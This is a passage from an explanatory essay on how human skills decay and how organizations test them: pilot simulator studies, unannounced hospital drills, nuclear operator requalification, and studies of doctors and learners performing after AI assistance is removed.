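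Navigation without the computer went much worse. Seven of the 16 pilots misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no significant error. Nearly all of them could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they remembered how to use the equipment, but they were losing track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it.

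The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments give false readings. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter was wrong, five pilots never checked the others, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

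Nearly all the pilots noticed the fault and would have passed a drill that tested only for that, but they had more trouble diagnosing it and keeping the aircraft safe in the meantime. Pilots who said their airline's training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier results for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that people keep a skill by following closely while a machine does the task. But the study had only 16 pilots, and less attentive people may also navigate worse whatever their habits.

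### Recent practice counts for more than experience

Pilots' manual flying skills also deteriorate with little practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand on basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

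In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared two groups at opposite extremes of total experience and recent practice. The 27 long-haul captains had about 15,000 hours each but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month. The 30 short-haul first officers had about 3,400 hours each and had averaged 16.6 landings. After an abandoned approach to Munich, the simulator disabled the autopilot and the pilots had to land by hand. Seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the limits allowed in a licensing test.

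The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference. But an airline that judged manual capability by flying hours would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

The airline assigned nearly all of these pilots to the test as part of their duty roster. Haslbeck and colleagues wanted to avoid volunteers, who they thought would tend to be more skilful. Casner's pilots were volunteers, which may partly explain why their steering looked better, although the two experiments also used different standards. An organization that lets staff choose whether to join a drill also risks testing mainly its more skilful people.

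Asking pilots how good they are is not a very reliable test of their skill. Haslbeck and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Gillen in which pilots rated their skills more highly than their flying justified. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline licence. The Seoul hospital staff who said they could write a paper prescription with guidelines may also have overestimated their ability.

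### The same emergency with and without warning

All these pilots knew they were being tested, even if they did not know what would go wrong. Casner, Geven and another airline pilot, Kent Williams, examined the effect of predictability in an experiment published in 2013. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots three emergencies in a simulator:

- A stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot has to lower the nose.
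- Wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground.
- An engine failure, which pulls the aircraft to one side.

Pilots practise all three emergencies. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies took the form used in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. They also took longer to respond, and their decisions and flying varied much more than an examiner would expect from a routine training session.

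Casner blamed drills in which "people know exactly what's coming and when". Geven thought such drills leave out recognition, because a pilot who knows the next exercise is a stall never has to work out that the aircraft is stalling.

However, this experiment both removed the pilots' warning and presented the emergency in a form they had never practised. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that it also reported no check on whether the pilots were surprised. They therefore gave 20 airline pilots the same stall once with warning and once without, and varied the order.

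Before either test, the pilots practised recovering from eight upsets, including four stalls. For the warned test, the researchers told them that a stall would occur as they crossed a landmark. For the surprise test, the researchers pretended that the stall exercises were over and that the next part concerned illusions of movement. They asked each pilot to rate how sick he felt on a scale printed low in the cockpit, and while he was looking at it, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

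| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met it with warning | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down enough, and not pull up too soon | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen of the 20 pilots met fewer of these standards when surprised, and none met more. They took an average of 4.1 seconds to respond without warning and 2.0 seconds with it. The deception worked, since on a scale from 0 to 10 they rated their surprise at 8.4 in the unannounced test and 1.4 in the announced one.

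Landman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the delay came from pilots looking away from the instruments. This delay may also have made the later steps harder, because a stall left uncorrected for two more seconds can roll the aircraft, and the pilot may be tempted to correct the roll first. But pilots look away from their instruments on real flights too, and several participants called the distraction realistic.

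Every pilot recovered safely in both tests, losing about 1,500 feet with warning and 1,700 without. Surprise therefore affected how well pilots followed the procedure far more than it affected the outcome, at least in a stall with plenty of height. The pilots were not fully proficient to begin with, since many missed steps even with a warning. Landman and colleagues could not rule out that thorough training would prevent surprise from disrupting the procedure.

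Giving the same people both tests also helps an organization decide what training they need. People who fail even the announced test probably need to relearn the procedure, while those who fail only the unannounced one still know the procedure but need practice in recognizing when to use it. An unannounced test alone wouldn't distinguish these cases, and the organization might spend months reteaching a procedure its staff still knew.

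### Practice with unpredictable failures

In *Study of airline pilots highlights the danger of relying on predictable scenarios*, Landman told Dolan (2018) that skills learned through scripted scenarios can be "brittle". She said it was still unclear how to train pilots for surprises, but she had promising results from her next experiment.

In that experiment, 20 airline pilots practised for about half an hour in a simulator that handled like a light twin-propeller aircraft, which was largely unfamiliar to them. All practised with engine failures and jammed rudders, in equal numbers. Ten learned in advance what would fail and how to respond, then repeated each failure before the next. The other ten learned only that something would go wrong. Their failures came in a mixed order, at different moments and in varying winds, and they heard what had happened only after their first attempt at each.

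The second group took longer to identify several of the failures during practice. Then all the pilots took off from a new airport for a test that combined the two problems. The right engine slowly lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. At low speed, the remaining engine could turn the aircraft more strongly than the controls could correct, so pilots had to land fast or with very little power, which neither group had practised.

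Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four others in the predictable-practice group lost control in the air, and three pilots in that group added power after losing control, which made the problem worse.

A manager who judged the two courses by how quickly pilots named the fault during practice would have chosen the wrong one. Pilots score well in predictable drills partly because the instructor has spared them the hardest part, which is working out what has gone wrong.

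The unpredictable practice did not make pilots better at handling surprises in general, however. In another test, the airspeed display gradually began to show a speed lower than the real one, a fault unrelated to anything they had practised. The two groups did about equally well, and their basic steering was also similar. The unpredictable practice seems to have given the second group a better understanding of how uneven engine power, speed and steering affect one another, which they could apply to a new problem of the same kind.

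The experiment was small, and because the test followed soon after the practice, it did not measure how long the advantage lasts. Three pilots in the successful group had briefly lost control during practice and may have learned from that, although the difference remained significant when they were excluded.

The Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM tried to teach pilots to handle surprise. In NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018), 40 volunteer pilots learned a short routine for regaining their composure before dealing with a problem. They became better at tasks such as gathering information after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone, but NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition to keep the benefit. This fits the research on skill decay. The benefit of a surprise session every few years would probably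 fade, as it does with other training.

### What regulators and airlines know

In 2013, the FAA changed its training rules to put more emphasis on manual flying and to add recovery from stalls and other upsets. That January, it also issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying. European rules now require pilot training to address surprise as well.

Such rules can improve training without showing a regulator how much manual capability pilots have. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA also lacked an adequate process for assessing pilots' manual skills and their ability to monitor the automation. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring,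 according to an Associated Press report published by PBS.

This was a serious gap because recent practice predicts manual skill better than experience does. Without knowing how often pilots fly by hand, a regulator can't easily tell which of them are likely to be losing the skill. A short simulator check may not reveal the loss either, since pilots may take it after a refresher.

Airlines can observe how pilots fly on ordinary days because aircraft record their own movements and software flags unusual ones. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that, in such data from one large airline, 30 percent of pilots used the rudder excessively and repeatedly after disconnecting the autopilot during an approach. No instructor had warned them or set up a scenario, so the data are evidence of how they fly in normal service.

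But pilots in the survey also said they avoided flying by hand because they did not want to trigger the alerts. Monitoring that could reveal a loss of manual skill therefore discourages the practice that would prevent it. The alert rate may also mislead the airline. Suppose 100 pilots each make one approach by hand every month, and 20 of these approaches set off an alert. If the 50 least confident pilots, who set off 15 of the alerts, stop flying by hand, the rate falls from 20 percent to 10 percent although nobody has improved. An airline would need to count hand-flown approaches as well as alerts, and convince its pilots that it would respond to an alert with practice rather than punishment.

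### Unannounced cardiac arrests on hospital wards

A nurse on an ordinary ward may go months without seeing a cardiac arrest, so hospitals can rarely wait for a real one to observe how staff resuscitate a patient. When a patient's heart stops pumping, whoever is nearest must start pushing on the chest at once to keep blood moving. Some patients also need an electric shock from a defibrillator, and their chances of survival fall with each minute of delay.

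In an unannounced drill, organizers typically put a mannequin in an empty bed, tell a nurse that this patient is not responding, and start a clock. The nurse has to recognize the arrest, call for help and begin compressions. A specialist resuscitation team then comes from wherever its members are working. An observer records the time of each step.

In *Simulation of In-Hospital Pediatric Medical Emergencies and Cardiopulmonary Arrests*, Hunt, Walker and colleagues (2008) timed staff responses in 34 unannounced drills simulating pediatric emergencies. In the cardiac-arrest scenarios, staff took a median of 1.5 minutes to start compressions and 4.3 minutes to ask for a defibrillator. Across all the drills, the first member of the resuscitation team arrived after a median of six minutes. In three-quarters of the drills, staff departed from the basic life-support guidelines.

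A training-room drill can easily miss those six minutes, because the team is already standing around the mannequin. On a real ward, the patient's survival may depend on what two or three nurses do before the specialists arrive, and an announced drill for the specialists could go perfectly without testing that period.

Every drill in this set was unannounced, so the set cannot show how much faster the staff would have been with notice. A hospital could find out by running both kinds. If nurses start compressions after 20 seconds in an announced drill and 90 seconds in an unannounced one, they know how to do compressions. They spent the other 70 seconds realizing that the heart had stopped, deciding to act, or moving furniture and finding equipment, and another course in compressions would do little to shorten that delay.

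### Cancelled drills and real patients

Organizers of a ward drill should cancel it if the resuscitation team is already treating someone or the ward has too few nurses to spare any. But cancelling removes the busiest shifts from the results.

Suppose a hospital plans 40 drills, half on quiet shifts and half on busy ones. Staff start compressions after one minute on a quiet shift and two minutes on a busy shift, so the true average is 90 seconds. If the hospital cancels 12 of the busy drills, the average of the remaining 28 is about 77 seconds. The hospital appears 13 seconds faster than it is, and the error grows with every busy drill it cancels. It should report cancellations together with the times, and reschedule drills cancelled on busy shifts for other busy shifts.

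Google's live tests were similarly biased towards quiet hours, but a ward drill can also delay treatment for someone whose heart has actually stopped. A second team should therefore be available, and one person should have the authority to end the drill immediately. The organizers also have to replace any equipment the staff use and remove every imitation drug. In early 2015, US health authorities warned that clinics had given patients imitation saline made for training, and that some of the patients had become ill.

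Staff have reason to object to unannounced drills because they did not agree to take part that day and may make mistakes in front of colleagues or patients. The pilots whom Landman and colleagues deceived had given written consent to an experiment that an ethics committee had approved, but a nurse who runs to a mannequin has had no such choice. She may also hurry less next time if she suspects that the alarm is another drill.

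Bad experiences can also do lasting harm to the skill. NLR warns that a pilot who associates stall training with failure may react more strongly to a real stall warning, and that professionals may be reluctant to admit they were surprised because it feels like losing face. An exercise designed to humiliate people could make them worse at the task and less willing to discuss it.

These objections justify limits on unannounced drills, but they don't justify announcing every drill. A hospital can tell new staff that it runs unannounced drills, without giving dates. It can discuss each drill with the participants straight afterwards and keep individual results out of their appraisals. It can also use announced practice for beginners, who need to learn the procedure before anyone tests whether they recognize when to use it.

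### When a repeated surprise stops working

Unannounced tests quickly lose their surprise when they are repeated. In Landman's stall experiment, the pilots had to believe that the stall exercises were over, and few of them would have believed the same story in a third test. On a ward, nurses can tell one another about a drill. If every drill uses the same mannequin in the same empty room, a nurse who sees someone wheeling it down the corridor also knows that a drill is coming.

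The schedule can also reveal when a test is coming. If a hospital promises one drill a month, staff can relax once it has taken place, and if none has occurred by the 30th, they know to expect one. Organizers could instead give every day a one-in-30 chance of a drill, regardless of when the last one took place, so that staff could not use past drills to predict the next. But more than a third of 30-day periods would then have no drill, so an organization that needs a minimum number would have to add some, preferably without telling staff the rule for adding them.

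Judging by Landman's second experiment, varying the content of a test matters more than leaving the test unannounced. Both groups knew that something would fail, and the group with varied practice gained from not knowing what would fail. But variation makes it harder to tell whether people are getting worse, as it does in Google's disaster tests.

An organization can prepare a set of scenarios that differ in patient, place, hour and first symptom but require the same response to the same standard, and choose among them at random each year. If the choice of scenario typically moves a result by 30 seconds in either direction, a single slow drill is weak evidence of decline. The average of 20 drills would typically move by only about seven seconds, so a 30-second decline would be fairly clear. Most wards could not run 20 drills a year, so a hospital would have to combine results from several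 wards, and might still fail to notice that one of them had lost the skill.

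## Nuclear reactor operators: required practice and regular tests

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires everyone licensed to operate a power reactor to pass a practical test each year, so nuclear plants have a result for each operator, whereas a hospital drilling its wards might have to rely on group averages. Operators must also work a minimum number of shifts, and those who fall short must work under supervision before resuming the job.

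Bainbridge's argument applies strongly to reactor operators because reliable plants often run from one refuelling to the next without stopping, so operators seldom start up or shut down a reactor. Most operators also rarely see a serious emergency.

### Seven shifts a quarter

*Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires operators to do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their licences active. Anyone on a normal rota easily works those 56 or 60 hours, so the quota mainly affects licence holders who have moved into jobs such as training or management.

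An operator who misses the quota must work 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague, in the position she is returning to. These hours must include a full tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers. The plant then certifies that she has done this and that her qualifications are current.

An operator could meet the quarterly quota and still spend more than five months away from the controls, by working five 12-hour shifts in the first week of January and five more in the last week of June. The NRC also interprets "annual" as once per calendar year, so a plant could test someone in January and not again until December of the following year, although most plants leave about 12 months between tests.

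Operators continue training between tests, in a continuous series of programmes that each last up to two years. The regulation lists 27 operations and faults for them to practise, on a simulator if necessary. They must practise 12 every year, including startup, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years, including control rods that will not move and a faulty automatic control system.

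A senior operator gets credit for an item on the list by directing a colleague who works the controls, and the NRC can approve a plant's own programme, designed from an analysis of the job, in place of the list.

### Inside a simulator test

*Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance*, a 2024 NRC inspection procedure, describes what the annual test should contain. Each operator takes part in at least two simulator scenarios with a crew and performs five tasks alone. In at least two of those tasks, the usual method fails and the operator has to use another.

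A scenario needs at least five malfunctions, including one after the crew has begun its emergency procedures. It also needs a major disturbance and two "critical tasks", which the crew must complete to keep the plant safe.

For example, a crew might start at full power with one pump out of service for maintenance. An instrument gives a false pressure reading, so an operator has to take over from the automatic controls that rely on it. A few minutes later, a pump supplying water to the steam generators stops. Then a tube bursts inside one of the generators and radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam system. The crew shuts down the reactor, but an emergency cooling pump fails to start automatically and a valve that should isolate the damaged generator won't close. The critical tasks are to start the pump by hand and to isolate the generator some other way before it overfills.

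Test designers have to define such tasks precisely. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* gives an example of a poorly defined task, in which an operator must start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet that standard.

These standards also explain how the NRC grades the tests it runs itself. Examiners score the crew from 1 to 3 on several questions in each of six areas, such as diagnosis, use of procedures and communication. One question directly measures manual capability: whether the crew took manual control of automatic functions when appropriate. A crew scores 3 if all its operators did so smoothly and without help, and 1 if it failed to control an important safety system by hand despite having plenty of time.

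A crew fails if it scores 1 on two questions in the same area. A single 1 is enough if the mistake endangered the plant or could have seriously affected the public.

Strong colleagues can hide an operator's weakness, because the crew may still pass if someone corrects a mistake in time. Examiners therefore question anyone who made a serious error and can fail that person individually. Each operator must also complete at least four of the five solo tasks.

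### What happens after a failure

The NRC expects everyone in a crew that fails a test to retrain and pass another before returning to licensed duties. The new test should be as demanding as the first, and it can't reuse any item unchanged. If the NRC ran the failed test, it must also reassess the operator before renewing their six-year licence.

If more than 20 percent of a plant's operators or crews fail, inspectors also record a performance deficiency against the plant, though usually not a violation. The NRC rates the seriousness of its findings by colour, from green through white and yellow to red. Under NRC guidance from 2005, a plant got a white finding if more than a third of its crews failed the operating test and a yellow one if more than half did. It got a red finding if more than half failed and it had also put a failed crew back on shift without retraining.

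At a plant with five crews, one failure would be exactly 20 percent and would not count as a deficiency. Two failures would lead to a white finding and three to a yellow one.

### Whether the tests separate strong operators from weak ones

Until March 1994, every operator had to pass an NRC-run test during the term of the licence (NRC, *Summary Of Licensed Operator Requalification Inspection Program Findings*, 1995). Plants now write, run and grade their own tests, which gives them some reason to set easy ones. The NRC gives its own test only if it loses confidence in a plant's testing.

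Inspectors try to prevent this by rating the difficulty of the tasks and marking any that are too easy as flawed. They also watch a test and check whether they agree with the plant's grades. The budget for all this, including time spent observing operators at work, is about 82 hours per site each year, which is modest for a nuclear plant.

The inspectors also collect each plant's failure rate every year, but the NRC's procedure sets thresholds without giving any results. Even a pass rate of 100 percent could mean either that the operators are excellent or that the test is easy. Comparing operators' scores with their later mistakes on shift would be much more informative.

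If the five solo tasks are a random sample of the job, an operator who can do 95 percent of the job's tasks has about a 98 percent chance of completing at least four. One who can do only 60 percent still has a 34 percent chance, so a single year's test would miss about a third of such operators. Their chance of passing three years in a row is only about 4 percent, and they would also have to pass the scenarios and a written exam every two years. Even so, a weak operator could work in the control room for a year or more before failing a test.

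### Keeping the test secret

Crews usually take the test in different weeks, so the first crew could tell the others what to expect. Inspectors check that each week's test repeats less than half of the tasks and scenario events already used in that round. They also check that the plant separates operators who have finished a scenario from those still waiting for it. Operators who help write a test can't be examined on the items they wrote.

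Under the NRC's *Integrity of examinations and tests*, a leak counts as compromising a test "regardless of intent", even if somebody discovers it in time. The NRC's *Integrity of Operator Licensing Examinations* (1998) describes several leaks of exams for new operators. At one plant, clerical staff found pages of an upcoming exam in a photocopier, and the exam was cancelled.

A subtler leak occurred while two applicants waited to enter the simulator. They asked the person supervising them which scenario they might get. He was careful not to confirm anything but answered "no" when they mentioned a particular one. There were only a few scenarios, so ruling one out could have helped the applicants guess what they would have to diagnose. The examiners therefore replaced the whole set.

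Exam secrecy also failed at Turkey Point, a nuclear plant in Florida, where an operator compromised his own written requalification exam. According to *NRC Cites Former Turkey Point Nuclear Plant Reactor Operator for Violation*, an NRC announcement republished by the watchdog group TMIA, his employer barred him from working his shift after the exam, withdrew his plant access and had his licence terminated. Decades earlier, the NRC had warned the industry about deliberate cheating in *Recent Felony Conviction for Cheating on Reactor Operator Requalification Tests* (1985).

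Operators can partly predict a test even if its content is kept completely secret. They know roughly when it will take place, and the NRC's standards recommend basing scenarios partly on the crew's recent training. They may therefore perform better than they would in an unfamiliar emergency, as Casner's pilots did.

### How practice, testing and retraining work together

The shift quota slows the loss of skill, the annual test can reveal a loss that happens anyway, and retraining or supervised shifts restore lost skill. An operator who never misses a shift can still forget an emergency procedure, and the plant might not discover this without the test. If there were no quota, a licensed manager could pass the test in the spring and not see the control room again until the following year.

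These rules also shorten the time needed to rebuild an operating crew. A licensed operator who has missed the quota can return after 40 supervised hours, while a typical class for new operators lasts around 18 months. A plant that loses several operators at once can therefore replace them much faster if some of its managers and trainers have kept their licences.

The 40-hour requirement is the same whether an operator has missed one quarter or been off shift for three years, provided that her other qualifications are current. The plant has to certify that she completed the hours, but the regulation does not require a separate test of her skill at the end. Gan and Gan argue that rules based on counted practice and tests at fixed intervals should secure a stated level of unaided performance for as long as it takes help to arrive. The number of hours worked is a poor measure of that performance.

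### Quiet shifts and unforeseen accidents

On shift, operators mostly practice running the plant in normal operation. An operator could meet the required hours for years without handling a serious emergency, so any emergency skill has to come from the simulator.

Simulator tests present faults far more often than normal operation does. An NRC-run scenario usually lasts 45 to 60 minutes and contains five to eight malfunctions. Operators know that something is about to go wrong, so the test shows little about whether they would notice a small fault at 4am after months of normal readings. NRC inspectors also watch crews in the real control room about four times a year, but they choose periods of heightened activity or risk.

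Scenarios must also stay within what the simulator can reproduce and what the plant's procedures cover, so a crew can pass every year without showing how it would handle an accident that has no procedure. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a tsunami cut power to control-room instruments, and operators used car batteries to restore some readings. A good score in a simulator with working instruments would have been weak evidence that they could do this.

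The arrangement also depends on conditions that few other organizations have. A reactor changes slowly, and each licence covers one facility, so a plant can build a copy of its control room and use it for years. The plant also has few enough operators to test them all. A software company that changes its systems every week would struggle to keep such a simulator up to date, and so would an organization that tests people who review the work of frequently updated AI models.

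Most organizations also lack a regulator that can withdraw someone's licence. A short-staffed manager has a strong reason to let a colleague who failed a test on Friday work on Monday. The NRC's rules make the consequences of that choice much more serious for the plant.

### Changes in 2026

The shift quota, supervised return and annual test were still in force in August 2026, and the NRC had last amended the relevant sections in December 2024. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists no rule change whose title mentions operator requalification, but a broader rule could still affect it. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would also apply to existing plants.

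The NRC has already adopted a different approach for some new reactors. Under Part 53, licensing rules it published in final form in March 2026, a plant can qualify as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" if its design meets the safety criteria without relying on people to deal with accidents. "Generally licensed" operators will replace individually licensed ones at these plants, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, in the eCFR, still requires the plants to provide initial and continuing training and to examine their operators.

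Lighter rules for operators make sense if these reactors can handle accidents without operator action. But if a design has an unforeseen flaw, its operators may have to step in after years of never having to.

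## What people can do after AI help is removed

Doctors who work with AI don't take a yearly test like the one for reactor operators, but in late 2021 four Polish clinics unintentionally began producing the results of a similar test.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well doctors do this is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI software can mark anything that looks like a growth on the live video.

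The clinics had joined a trial of AI software for colonoscopy that came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors could not choose when to have help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) retrospectively compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic, while the doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

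Before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without the software (22.4 percent). Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

This is a good test of unaided performance because the doctors were treating real patients with their usual equipment, and the researchers collected the data only afterwards, so the doctors could not prepare for it. It also measured their work over months, whereas a drill might fall on an unusually good or bad day. Its main weakness is that it had no comparison group of clinics that went without AI over the same months.

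The fall also did not extend to the more dangerous growths. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after the software arrived as before, and they found cancer in eight examinations, compared with six before. If they were missing more growths, these may have been mostly the less dangerous ones.

### Other explanations for the fall

Patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found about the same fall in detection. They could not adjust for every difference, and they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for an examination.

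The clinics also got busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists.

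But the study counted only diagnostic examinations. Some of the extra ones presumably filled appointments previously used for screening, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did. The suspension could still matter by changing which patients the doctors examined. Budzyń and colleagues list it as a possible cause that they cannot rule out.

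The doctors may have put in less effort on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and focused without it. The time each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera would have been the most useful check on this, but the clinics' data did not include it.

With the software on, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of examinations, fewer than the 28.4 percent they had found without it in the autumn. In a randomized trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have brought the autumn rate to about 34 percent. If the doctors had searched less carefully only when the software was off, their results with it on should have held up. Detection seems to have fallen on days with and without the software. The cause could have been the new patients, the schedule, or a general decline in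 how carefully the doctors searched, since the software can mark only what the doctor brings into view.

Forgetting through lack of practice is the least convincing explanation. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. They did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, not far below the 795 in the first. Pilots who lose their manual skills have usually gone much longer with much less practice. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

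Detection rates fell at all four clinics, but they fell most at the two that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good autumn could partly explain this, since a clinic that has been lucky tends to return to its normal level. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent and the 14 men's from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a difference nobody has explained. The women did only about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall, and the men's decline on its own could be chance.

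### Replies and later studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, accept that detection fell but disagree that this is a reason to give up AI. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to something else. A doctor might spend less time scanning each frame for growths and more time bringing the whole bowel lining into view. They consider this shift unsafe only if the organization fails to preserve the skills it would need when the AI is absent or wrong.

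The Polish team replied to this and other letters that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and they asked for proper trials. Yuichi Mori, a member of the team, has since worked on a study that found no lasting fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

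| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. An average over the whole final period could easily hide a short-lived loss. Comparing each doctor's first 20 examinations after AI was removed with the later ones would help show whether such a loss occurred.

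The Norwegian trial is less reassuring than it looks. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors would allow a true fall from 28 percent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations each in the final period. These doctors also had about a year and a half more experience by then, so ordinary learning could have offset some loss of skill. The trial counted only growths of 5 millimetres or more, so it would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

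A three-year study at a single Japanese centre is harder to reconcile with the Polish result. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 examinations in rooms with and without AI. The doctors' detection without AI did not decline, even though they worked in both kinds of room, much as the Polish doctors alternated between days. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Alternating between AI and unaided work therefore does not seem to make doctors worse by itself.

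The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the Japanese study's findings but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found far more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and wondered whether the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argued that these cancers, which averaged 2 centimetres across, were too large for the software to make much difference, so the patients had probably differed in ways their matching missed. That is plausible, but it also weakens their reassurance about doctors' skill, because a gradual decline in that skill could be hidden if the patients were changing too.

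The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of AI deskilling clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. That study has no comparison group and covers only a few months, and the two longer studies do not support its finding. The finding is a reason to measure unaided detection at clinics that use AI, but it is not enough to conclude that AI made the doctors in the study less skilful.

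### Taking AI away after fifteen minutes

Randomly assigning who gets AI can fix the largest problem with the Polish study. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments that did this, with 1,222 people in total.

In the first experiment, people solved 12 problems with fractions. Some had an AI assistant that had been given the answers, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent in the control group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. They also skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent in the control group.

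Part of that gap came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this check without knowing any arithmetic. The rule removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members.

Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second, larger experiment. They gave everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a panel of worked solutions that disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent, or 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment on reading comprehension found a larger gap, 76 percent against 89 percent, and more skipping in the AI group.

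People do not forget how to multiply fractions in fifteen minutes. Some of the loss clearly came from reduced effort, because people could skip problems without penalty and their pay did not depend on their answers. But skipping explains only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Wrong answers account for the rest. Some may have come from careless attempts and others from a lack of practice, because the control group had just worked through similar problems by themselves.

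How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may already have been more motivated. The groups did about equally well on the easy problems at the start.

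### Developers who never learned the library

Most people in those experiments could already do the task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) chose a task that none of their participants could do yet. The 52 software developers, mostly junior, used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of them completed two coding tasks with access to the web and written instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. All 52 then took a quiz on reading code, finding errors and understanding the library.

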